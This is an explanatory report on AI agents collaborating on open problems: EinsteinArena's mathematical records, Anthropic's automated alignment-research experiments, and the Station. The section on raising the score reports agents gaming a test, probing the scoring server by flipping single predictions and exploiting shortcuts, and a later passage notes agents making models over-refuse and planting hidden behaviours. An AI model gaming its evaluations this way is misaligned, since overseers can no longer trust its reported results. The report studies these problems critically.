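EinsteinArena is a website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems, under whatever instructions their owners give them. In the team experiments, by contrast, one group of researchers chose the models, wrote the instructions and set the budget. The AI company Together AI launched EinsteinArena on March 19, 2026, with researchers at Stanford University. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the site's agents had beaten the best earlier human and AI solutions to 11 problems.

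Each problem comes with a verifier, a leaderboard and a discussion board. Agents can download the verifier's code to test their solutions on their own computers before submitting them. They can also download other agents' best solutions. To take first place, a solution must beat the leader by a minimum amount, which the organizers set for each problem so that rounding differences and trivial edits don't change the lead. New agents must complete a small computation that deters spam, but their owners don't have to identify themselves.

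The design resembles the MathWorks contests, except that a solution on EinsteinArena is usually a list of numbers rather than a program. Anyone who copied a MathWorks program also got the method. An agent that downloads a list of numbers gets an exact copy of the answer, but to learn the method it has to read about it on the discussion board or work it out again.

The number of records also can't be compared with the number that independent search would produce, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. EinsteinArena stores a submission only if it improves on the same agent's previous best, and agents can test any number of solutions offline.

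### Eleven unequal records

The table lists the 11 records that Bianchi and colleagues report. The last column gives the results that the organizers' own agents had obtained, according to Together AI's *EinsteinArena state-of-the-art results* (April 1, 2026).

| Problem | Earlier best | EinsteinArena, May | Together AI's own result, April 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing number in dimension 11 (higher is better) | 593 | 604 | not listed |
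| Prime number theorem (higher) | 0.92129 | 0.99490 | 0.994179 |
| Flat polynomials (lower) | 1.34093 | 1.28093 | 1.280932 |
| Third autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.4556 | 1.4523 | 1.454555 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9626 | 0.961206 |
| Edges vs. triangles (higher) | −0.71249 | −0.71171 | −0.712256 |
| Distance ratio of 16 points (lower) | 12.889266 | 12.889230 | 12.889230 |
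| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380876 | 0.380871 | 0.380871 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.5028629 | 1.5028609 | 1.50286286 |
| Tammes problem, 50 points (higher) | 0.5134719 | 0.5134721 | 0.5134721 |
| Circles in a rectangle (higher) | 2.365832133 | 2.365832255 | 2.3658323759 |

Several of these improvements are tiny. In the Tammes problem, the goal here is to place 50 points on a sphere as far apart as possible, and the new arrangement increases the smallest distance between any two points by 0.0000002.

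The public platform contributed little to two of the largest improvements. Together AI states that its results for flat polynomials, the prime number theorem and the second and third autocorrelation inequalities predate the launch. The organizers' agents had made 99% of the gain on the prime number problem and practically all of the gain on flat polynomials by then. In five of the 11 rows, the EinsteinArena figure is no better than the organizers' own at the published precision.

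The prime number result may not be a record. The earlier best score listed is from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, but Bianchi and colleagues chose the problem partly because people already had much better solutions. The problem's verifier also tests one condition at ten million random points instead of everywhere, so a high score does not prove that a solution is valid.

The list of records has changed too. In April, Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) also counted 11 records, but it left out Erdős's problem and the second autocorrelation inequality and instead included two geometry problems that are missing from the later table.

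### The kissing number in eleven dimensions

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is six, as anyone can check with seven coins. In 1694 Isaac Newton thought the answer in three dimensions was 12, while the astronomer David Gregory thought a 13th sphere might fit. Mathematicians proved Newton right only in the early 1950s. Quanta Magazine (2025) notes that the problem has helped researchers analyse atomic structures and construct error-correcting codes.

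Mathematicians know the exact kissing number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions, finding a valid arrangement of N spheres proves that the number is at least N. In dimension 11, the best known arrangement had 582 spheres for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov raised the figure to 592 in 2022. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, which covers this and two other records, describes him as a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve then raised the figure to 593.

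EinsteinArena asked for 594. If the central sphere has radius 1 and sits at the origin, the centres of the others are at distance 2 from it, and any two of them must be at least 2 apart. The verifier adds up the shortfalls:

penalty = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − distance between the two centres)

An arrangement is valid only if its penalty is zero. Bianchi and colleagues describe how the agents got there:

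1. An agent called CHRONOS submitted arrangements with large overlaps and reduced them little by little. These were tweaks.
2. An agent called Gradient found a different arrangement with a penalty of 0.156, which was a leap. Progress then reached a plateau, as CHRONOS and others made only small improvements to it.
3. On April 8, alpha_omega_agents submitted another new arrangement, with a penalty of 0.0119. This second leap cut the penalty to a thirteenth.
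4. CHRONOS, alpha_omega_agents and an agent called KawaiiCorgi reduced the remaining overlaps by many orders of magnitude, again through tweaks. The same 17,088 pairs of spheres stayed in contact throughout.
5. KawaiiCorgi replaced the penalty with a different objective, which cut the error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.
6. KawaiiCorgi rounded the result to exact values, and the penalty fell to zero.

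The new objective in step 5 used a simple geometric fact. If two spheres just touch, the lines from the origin to their centres form an angle of 60 degrees, so the inner product of the two centres is 2 × 2 × cos 60° = 2. KawaiiCorgi minimized the squared deviations from this value:

sum of (cᵢ · cⱼ − 2)²

The published formula sums over all pairs of spheres, but the sum can reach zero only if it covers just the pairs that should touch, since spheres on opposite sides cannot have an inner product of 2. KawaiiCorgi approximated the problem by linear equations, which a standard method can solve efficiently. When an exact solution exists, repeating the approximation can roughly square a small error each time, so three rounds could reduce the error from 10⁻¹⁰ to below 10⁻⁵⁰. Together AI's account gives the error before this step as 10⁻¹³. The spheres barely moved, so the new solution was a tweak,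 though finding it took a new method.

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which was too few to check these solutions. The organizers had to improve the verifier overnight, and it eventually used 80 digits. But a solution with an error of even 10⁻⁵⁰ is still not exact. KawaiiCorgi found that most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers and rounded them. The resulting arrangement proves that 594 spheres fit, so this gain doesn't depend on how solutions were scored.

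### From 594 to 604

The next ten spheres came instead from a project that the organizers directed. Bianchi and colleagues write that after the agents reached 594, "we had agents build on their result". These agents used the rounding technique to reach 600 "with relative ease".

An agent then compared the arrangements for 594 to 600 spheres and found that they all shared 496 centres. Sixteen of these lie at +2 and −2 on the first eight coordinate axes. The other 480 have four coordinates of +1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, with 30 choices of the four positions and 16 combinations of signs for each. All 496 centres are at distance 2 from the origin, and no two have an inner product above 2.

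To get past 600, the agent kept these 496 centres and added 108 whose coordinates are not whole numbers. It replaced the last three coordinate axes with a tilted set:

u₁ = (2, 1, 2)/3, u₂ = (2, −2, −1)/3, u₃ = (1, 2, −2)/3

Most of the new centres have ±1 in two of the first eight positions, plus √2 times one of the tilted directions u₁, u₂ and u₃. The tilt keeps their spheres from overlapping the old ones. Some of the 496 old centres have ±1 in one of the same two positions and ±1 on one of the last three axes. No entry of u₁, u₂ or u₃ is larger than 2/3, so the inner product with such a centre is at most 1 + √2 × 2/3, or about 1.94. Without the tilt, it could reach 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and the spheres would overlap.

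This last step was only partly incremental. The new arrangement keeps 82% of its centres from earlier ones, but the rest required an idea that rounding to whole numbers would not have produced.

By April 11, three days after the second leap, the record was 604. Of the 11 additional spheres, the public agents added one and the directed extension added ten, the same number as Ganzhinov's improvement in 2022. The extension clearly depended on the public work, because it started from the 594 arrangement and used KawaiiCorgi's technique. It is therefore good evidence of a ratchet, but much weaker evidence that unrelated agents will organize such work without direction.

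### Inferring lineages from similar solutions

In the MathWorks contests, researchers could trace individual lines of code. Bianchi and colleagues had only lists of numbers, so they inferred lineages from how similar the solutions were. They described each kissing arrangement by 140 features, such as the distribution of angles between spheres, and each solution to the second autocorrelation inequality by 823. They put the features on a common scale and calculated the distance d between every two submissions. The similarity is then

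s = e^(−d/m)

where m is the median distance over all pairs. A submission's parent is the most similar earlier one, provided that s is at least 0.48 if the two came from different agents, or 0.42 if they came from the same one. Submissions without a close enough predecessor count as new starting points.

The threshold for different agents is fairly lenient. Similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37, at the median distance, and the threshold of 0.48 corresponds to 73% of that distance. Searching for the best match also makes accidental parents more likely. If 5% of unrelated pairs were that close, a submission with 30 unrelated predecessors would still be assigned a parent 79% of the time. However, most submissions were near-duplicates, which makes the median distance small and the threshold stricter than it sounds. Bianchi and colleagues chose 0.48 by hand and did not compare the resulting lineages with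 shuffled ones.

Even very high similarity does not prove copying, because two agents may have started from the same published solution or reached the same optimum independently. The method can also miss real influence. For example, an agent that learned KawaiiCorgi's technique from the discussion board and applied it to a different arrangement would appear to have no connection with KawaiiCorgi.

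The kissing lineage is more convincing because it rests on more than similarity. Bianchi and colleagues state that KawaiiCorgi started from the arrangement that alpha_omega_agents had submitted, and the two agents' arrangements share an intricate pattern of contacts. The successive improvements meet the four core criteria for cumulative culture. A download log would provide similar evidence for other problems, although agents can also see solutions on the website.

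### A finer grid

The second autocorrelation inequality shows a more gradual kind of progress. Take a function f that is never negative, and slide a mirror image of it across the original. The overlap at each position gives a second function g, the autoconvolution of f. The task is to make g as flat as possible, according to the ratio

∫g² / (∫g × the maximum of g)

A perfectly flat g would score 1. If f is constant over an interval, g is a triangle and the score is 2/3. The best human solution scored 0.9015 and AlphaEvolve's scored 0.9610.

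Agents represent f as a series of steps. Earlier AI systems had used 50,000 steps. An agent run by Together AI doubled the number to 100,000, and several others refined the result until one called JSAgent reached 0.962214. ClaudeExplorer then used 400,000 steps and reached 0.962643. This last improvement accounts for about a quarter of the total gain over AlphaEvolve. Any function with 50,000 steps can also be written with 100,000, and the extra steps allow a closer fit to the ideal shape, so adding steps can improve the score without a new idea. Since the agents refined f and increased the number of steps together, the scores do not show how much each contributed.

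The agents also shared Dinkelbach's method, a technique from 1967 that makes ratios easier to maximize. If N is the numerator, D the denominator and λ the current ratio, any function for which N − λD is positive has a ratio above λ. An agent can therefore maximize N − λD, update λ and repeat. Several agents reported on the discussion board that the method had improved their results, which is a case of diffusion.

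The gain over earlier work is also smaller than it appears in Bianchi and colleagues' table, which omits a result from another system, ImprovEvolve. According to Together AI's list, ImprovEvolve had already reported 0.96258 without releasing its solution. Compared with that result, EinsteinArena improved the record by 0.00006 instead of 0.0016.

### Whether interaction caused the progress

Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the largest gains came from interaction between agents rather than from one unusually strong run. James Zou, one of the platform's creators, went further in a talk, saying that agents working alone could not reach the kissing result. AI Engineer's *Einstein Arena* (2026), a summary of the talk, points out that he offered no controlled comparison to separate the effect of collaboration from that of more computation.

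Without such a comparison, we know that KawaiiCorgi used another agent's arrangement, but not whether it needed to. The operators of alpha_omega_agents might have finished the work alone a few days later. A public contest also attracts many agents with different models, prompts and amounts of computing time, so the best would probably do well even if they never communicated. Owners chose whether to take part and which problems to attempt, so the participants are not a representative sample. Park and colleagues' controlled team tests largely avoided these limitations.

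People also contributed more than the leaderboard shows. The site accepts submissions only from agents, but their owners can tell them what to try. Together AI reports that the student who ran ClaudeExplorer "actively collaborated with Claude", offering suggestions while Claude wrote the code.

It is also unclear how much the discussion boards mattered. Bianchi and colleagues sorted the posts by keywords and found that 34% of those about the kissing number concerned hidden structure in the arrangements, the kind of regularity that made rounding possible. But this count does not show whether agents used the posts. The documented dependence between alpha_omega_agents and KawaiiCorgi came through a downloadable solution, so a leaderboard without discussion might have been enough.

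Interaction achieved little on Erdős's minimum overlap problem. The task is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size so that the most common difference between a member of the first set and a member of the second occurs as few times as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce the differences −2, −1, 1 and 2, once each. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} are worse because they produce −2 twice. Mathematicians want to know how small the highest count can be, as a fraction of n, when n becomes very large.

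The organizers' internal agents supplied the top solution on the leaderboard. By mid-April, more than ten agents had submitted 22 solutions and opened 37 discussion threads, but none had beaten it.

### Rivals without a forum

Systems that did not use EinsteinArena made similar progress on the Erdős problem, both before and after it launched. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) introduced TTT-Discover, which keeps training a language model while the model works on a single problem. TTT-Discover set the record that Bianchi and colleagues use as their baseline. In February, *Aster* (2026) described a system that beat this record in 40 iterations, partly by dividing its function into 8,192 steps instead of 600. In April, *Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presented SimpleTES, which generates solutions in parallel, scores them and refines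 the promising ones. It beat the organizers' result using gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI.

| Source of the solution | Upper bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| TTT-Discover, January 2026 | 0.380876 |
| Aster, February 2026 | 0.380874 |
| Together AI's internal agents, by April 1, 2026 | 0.380871 |
| SimpleTES, April 2026 | 0.380868 |

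Bianchi and colleagues acknowledge the SimpleTES result in a footnote, so one of their 11 records had already been beaten when they counted them. They do not mention Aster.

These rivals may also have learned from one another's published papers and solutions. Zou co-wrote the papers on TTT-Discover, EinsteinArena and SimpleTES, and may have carried ideas between those projects. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web while it works, and includes a program for the Erdős problem that downloads existing solutions and refines the best one. A record set by such a system may be partly based on the work of the agents it appears to have beaten.

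A published solution helped a system called ThetaEvolve get a far better result on the first autocorrelation inequality, where lower values are better. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* reports that ThetaEvolve reached 1.50681 from scratch and 1.50314 when it started from AlphaEvolve's solution of 1.50317. It improved on that solution by only 0.00003, and it did so without a discussion board or other active agents.

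The kissing record has lasted longer. In September 2026, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) and *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both still gave 604 as the best result in dimension 11. Yang and colleagues also mention that agents in a simulated world called the Station later matched the record with exact arrangements of 604 spheres. It is harder to tell whether the remaining nine records still stand because, as Together AI notes, no central list tracks progress on such problems.

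Yang and colleagues used a multi-agent system called Qiushi Engine to set records in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55, but they did not improve dimension 11. One organization ran the system, without a public forum. Some gains were large, such as 8,736 additional spheres in dimension 43, while dimensions 25 and 27 gained only one each. Comparing these gains with EinsteinArena's by number of spheres would mean little, because arrangements in these dimensions contain hundreds of thousands or millions of spheres.

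Qiushi Engine also built on earlier work, and its sources are easier to trace than EinsteinArena's because Yang and colleagues name them. In dimension 25, the system started with a published arrangement of 197,579 spheres and moved a layer of 552 of them together, which made room for one more. In dimensions 49 to 55, it enlarged a published set of 7,069 lines to 7,077 and used the larger set to build all seven new arrangements.

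Two months later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) cited those results and apparently surpassed them in the same seven dimensions. Its author chose the problem, the approach and the experiments, and a single AI agent wrote and ran the code.

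## Nine Claude agents with a forum: Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published an experiment in which nine Claude agents spent five days on one open problem in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents shared their findings and code as they went. Unlike EinsteinArena's organizers, Anthropic controlled who took part and how much computing time they used.

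### Performance gap recovered

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, known as weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on the labels. At worst, the stronger model learns to repeat the weak model's mistakes. Ideally, it learns the intended task despite the errors and outperforms the weak model.

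Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report on the experiment, used two small open models. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. In the main task, a model had to pick the better of two chatbot answers. The score was

performance gap recovered = (result − weak baseline) / (result with true labels − weak baseline)

Suppose the teacher picks the better answer 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. If the student reaches 65% with the teacher's labels, it has recovered (65 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 0.25, of the gap. To score 0.97, it would need to reach 79.4%.

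Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had its own sandbox, an isolated computer environment where it could train models. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, upload their code and download each other's. A separate server held the correct labels. Agents could send it predictions as often as they liked, but it returned only a score.

Wen and colleagues did not tell the agents how to organize their work. In earlier trials, agents given a fixed sequence of steps had done worse, because they went straight from an untested idea to a full training run. Agents without a fixed sequence usually ran a small experiment first.

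### How fair the human comparison is

The agents' best method recovered 0.97 of the gap. Finding it took about 800 agent-hours and $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap.

The agents had about 800 hours, roughly seven times the 112 hours that two people working eight hours a day would put in over a week. The researchers adjusted methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The result therefore compares the agents' inventions with methods that already existed, and we don't know what two researchers would have invented in 800 hours.

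Still, 0.23 does not seem to reflect a lack of effort. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had tried several changes to weak-to-strong training with the same weak model and a different student, and got mostly negative results.

A bigger problem is that the agents could submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, which let them use the test to choose between methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it was therefore no longer a true test, but they don't report how many submissions the agents made. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, since the best method also worked on other data, but it may have contributed to the last few steps.

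### Where the methods came from

The technical report does not trace how the 0.97 method arose or which agents contributed to it. It describes five other methods, which scored between 0.62 and 0.93. The best of these five works as follows:

1. It searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates better answers from worse ones, without using any labels.
2. It trains the model mostly on examples where this pattern agrees with the weak teacher.
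3. It makes small random changes to the model and moves toward those that make its choices more confident and more consistent. A consistent model picks the same answer when the two appear in the opposite order.
4. It repeats the process 16 times and combines the predictions.

The method that scored 0.68 looks more like a tweak of human work. One of the researchers' four baselines trained the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. The agents' method trains first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them. The agents had the code for the baseline, so they may well have built on it, but the similarity doesn't prove that they did.

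There is some indirect evidence that agents used each other's findings. During development, Wen and colleagues tried three ways of sharing them. Agents did best when every finding was copied into their own sandbox, where they could browse. They did worse when they had to query a remote database, because they could find only what they thought to search for. If the agents had ignored the findings, the sharing method should have made little difference. But these trials were preliminary, and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale.

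None of the April runs left out the forum or used a single agent for all 800 hours, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of sharing. Nine agents working separately might also have reached 0.97.

### Same or different starting directions

Wen and colleagues tested the effect of starting directions by giving each agent in one team a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine got no suggestions, and both teams had the forum.

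The team with different directions improved faster and finished higher. According to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the other team reached almost three times the human score, which puts it just under 0.69.

To measure crowding, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families and calculated the Shannon entropy of the mix:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

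Here p is the share of agents working in a given family. If nine agents work in nine different families, the entropy is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. It is 1.58 bits if they split evenly among three families, and zero if they all work in the same one. In the team without directions, entropy fell quickly as agents gathered around a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Giving agents different directions largely prevented this.

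People in the groups in Derex and Boyd's remedy game converged because they copied each other, but the agents probably converged partly because of the language model itself. When Wen and colleagues asked Claude to write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, those ideas also leaned heavily toward self-training. Removing the forum might therefore not have been enough to stop the agents from converging.

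Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described choosing the research directions as the only meaningful role people played in the work. But people also chose the problem and built the tests, and the agents' later behaviour suggests this was at least as important. With only one team in each condition, the difference between 0.97 and 0.69 could be partly luck.

### What carried over to other tasks

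A rising score can mean the agents are learning how to train a strong model with a weak teacher, or only how to do well on one set of chat questions. To find out which, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, checking math answers and checking code. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods.

The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code. The code result was about twice the best human-tuned one. The second method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at code. It relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. So some of what the agents learned was general, but how much depended on the method and the task.

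Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. It improved the model by half a point, within the margin of error. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one that scored 0.78, so the test does not show how the method that scored 0.97 would have done.

The method tries to correct the weak teacher's labels. It first gets the untrained strong model's probability for each answer, then estimates how reliable the teacher is on examples of that kind and combines the two with Bayes' rule. Suppose the teacher picks answer A and is right 70% of the time, while the strong model gives B an 80% chance of being better. The weights are then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for A and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for B. This gives B a probability of 63%, so the method changes the label to B. If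 the strong model gives B only 55%, the weights are 0.315 for A and 0.165 for B, and the method keeps the teacher's label.

In the production test, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited these preferences badly, because they asked the model to answer A or B without letting it reason first. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data used to develop them.

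### Raising the score without solving the problem

Some agents found ways to score well that were unrelated to weak supervision. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so the student model could choose that answer without relying on its teacher. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They could also find a correct label by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score from the scoring server rose. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

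None of the researchers had predicted these methods, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that involved cheating.

Ordinary tests on new data don't always expose such shortcuts. Wen and colleagues set aside harder or differently sourced questions for each task, and some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on those too. For many mathematics problems, the most common answer is usually right, so a method that picks it can pass a test on new problems without helping to answer the research question. The researchers therefore used only the chat task for the main experiment, and they recommend testing methods on entirely different tasks.

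### The follow-up on ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic published a larger experiment that addressed some of these weaknesses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents train small open models to stop ten kinds of bad behavior. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours.

The agents began with a shared survey of published methods. An agent started each round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on its earlier attempts. It read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a method and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitoring program checked the code for rule violations, such as training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted the score and code to the forum.

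Each failure had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests scores (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2)^(1/3), or 43%. If it makes no progress on the third test, it scores zero however well it does on the others, so agents could not win by specializing in one test.

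| Failure | Methods proposed | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (gaming a stated goal) | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a text) | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination (claims that a source does not support) | 200 | 40% |
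| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 221 | 26% |

The gains extended beyond the tests the agents could see. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a hidden test. The researchers then chose one leading method for each failure and found that it still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In nearly all cases, the trained models also behaved better in Petri, an auditing tool in which another AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. Petri provides the most independent evidence because neither the agents nor the researchers had used it to choose these methods.

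The methods that produced these improvements may also have weakened the model's general abilities. A method was disqualified only if it clearly damaged them, and a drop of less than about 11 points could go undetected. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Another version of the report, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), claims only that the methods "largely" preserve general capability.

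For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people could not test or revise their proposals, while the agents' best method was the highest scoring of about 150 attempts. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six people's proposals closed an average of 20%. The agents' best method, however, did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

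### Progress on one test

The clearest evidence that a method can fit one test without generalizing comes from teams that Chen and colleagues scored on a single test. One team worked on prompt injection and closed 70.9% of the gap on its test. When the researchers tried its best method on two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different test. All three improved on their own test, but their best methods made almost no difference on average on the tests they had not seen.

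These teams could keep their improvements and build on them, as cumulative culture requires, but they mostly accumulated knowledge of one test. The main experiment did better because a method had to succeed on several tests at once.

Even with several tests, the later gains on the leaderboard may have been less useful than they appear. Chen and colleagues ran Petri on methods from different parts of two leaderboards. On deception, where a lower score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The methods from the middle of the leaderboard achieved nearly all the benefit. They tested only four methods for each failure, so Chen and colleagues can't rule out slow progress in the upper half.

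Agents could also make a model look safer by making it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a separate week-long run, 12 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The best accepted method scored 21.6 out of 100. The researchers rejected every method that scored higher, including one that reached 48.0, because the models refused too many harmless requests.

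### A run without the forum

The follow-up included a run without the forum and leaderboard, a comparison that the April experiment lacked. On sycophancy, the comparison favours sharing, since the full system closed 23.3% of the gap in its first 150 scored methods, while five agents that could not see each other's results closed 17.1%.

This is weak evidence, however, because the researchers ran each condition only once. Another run, which had no internet access but kept a literature survey prepared beforehand, closed 29.4% of the gap. It beat the full system by six points, the same margin by which the full system beat the run without the forum. Losing internet access is unlikely to make agents better at research, so a difference of six points could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues say that results varied by more than this when they repeated a condition.

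The researchers tested starting directions more thoroughly, and the results don't match those from April. Agents did about as well in 30 runs that each began with a human researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, the researchers also compared three kinds of team, with seven runs of each: teams with no human idea, teams with one idea for all five agents, and teams with a different idea for each agent. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

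Teams with different ideas tried more varied methods at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, entropy was near 0.4 bits for all three kinds of team, roughly the value if ten of the last eleven methods belonged to the same family.

Differences between the two experiments might explain the conflict. The directions in April were vague, while the human ideas in August were detailed proposals that agents had to implement before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues had already found that agents did much worse when they started from specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The August agents also had a survey of the literature, which may have given them all the same view of what was promising. But the April experiment had only one team per condition, so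 the benefit of different directions may be smaller than it seemed.

Convergence was not always harmful. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents began by training models on examples of good answers. About halfway through, most switched to pairs of better and worse answers, a method that had started to score higher. The technique seems to have spread through the forum, although agents could also have found it in the survey.

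### A second test on a production model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether such methods work on Anthropic's own models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken from before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

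This is a much better result than the half-point gain in April, but it does not show that methods transfer from small models to large ones, because Sonnet 5 worked directly on the model it was meant to improve. Sonnet 5 also used Petri to choose between its attempts, so Petri was no longer an independent check. The 65% covers only ten known failures, while Anthropic's own training also had to address other failures.

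Many alignment problems have no good test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. On problems that people find hard to judge, mistakes can go unnoticed and later work can build on them.

A badly chosen test can have the opposite effect. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about experiments at the organization Arcadia Impact, describes a run in which a group of Claude agents with a shared leaderboard had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. The test was so easy that the agents reached the top score almost immediately. They then devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. A second run went much the same way. The researchers consider this project the most successful of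 the three they describe, and suggest that the agents pursued the purpose of the task because there was no score left to raise.

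## Accumulation without a score: the Station and TerraLingua

Most research questions have no automatic score. A researcher studying how a neural network plans ahead can run experiments, but has no number to measure whether their explanation is improving. Agents working on such questions have to judge for themselves which results to keep.

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced a simulated research community in which agents choose their own topics, run experiments and publish papers for each other. No central program coordinates them. The agents first worked on problems with a score, and a later study tested what they could do without one.

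### How the Station works

The Station usually has six agents, which run on models from different companies. Time passes in ticks, and in each tick every agent receives one update and gives one response. Agents can request experiments, which a coding assistant programs and runs. They can also send private messages, post on a public forum and submit papers to an archive. An automated reviewer decides which papers to accept, using guidelines modelled on those of a conference workshop.

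An agent can stay for at most 150 ticks. When it leaves, a new agent running the same model replaces it and may take over its name and private notes, so Noesis II is followed by Noesis III. Accepted papers remain in the archive for everyone, but new agents spend their first 20 ticks in isolation, much like MathWorks's contestants on the day of darkness, and during that time can read only their own predecessors' records.

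The Station's agents have matched or beaten the best known results on scored problems several times. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) covers 12 construction problems that AlphaEvolve had also attempted, plus two further case studies. The agents obtained results new to the literature on five problems, including a set of exact 604-sphere arrangements that matched EinsteinArena's record.

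They also improved the lower bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem. EinsteinArena's agents had worked on the upper bound, which a single good example can lower. Raising the lower bound requires proving that no way of splitting the numbers can do better than a certain value.

Another result was an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in geometries with finitely many points. The family gives a general method for building these sets, whereas a list of coordinates describes only one. The agents also wrote theorems and analyses explaining how their constructions work, so others could learn the method as well as the answer. In mathematics, however, agents can still tell that they have made progress from a better score or a valid proof.

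### Three papers without their findings

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, removed that help. They picked three papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave the agents each paper's main question and the materials to investigate it, but not its findings. The agents had no internet access. The papers asked:

- whether a network that has learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error makes plans, and how these guide its moves;
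- whether a language model's outputs for different texts share a few underlying patterns that could help to predict or generate text;
- how a recurrent neural network, which reads its input one step at a time, stores recent inputs and forgets old ones.

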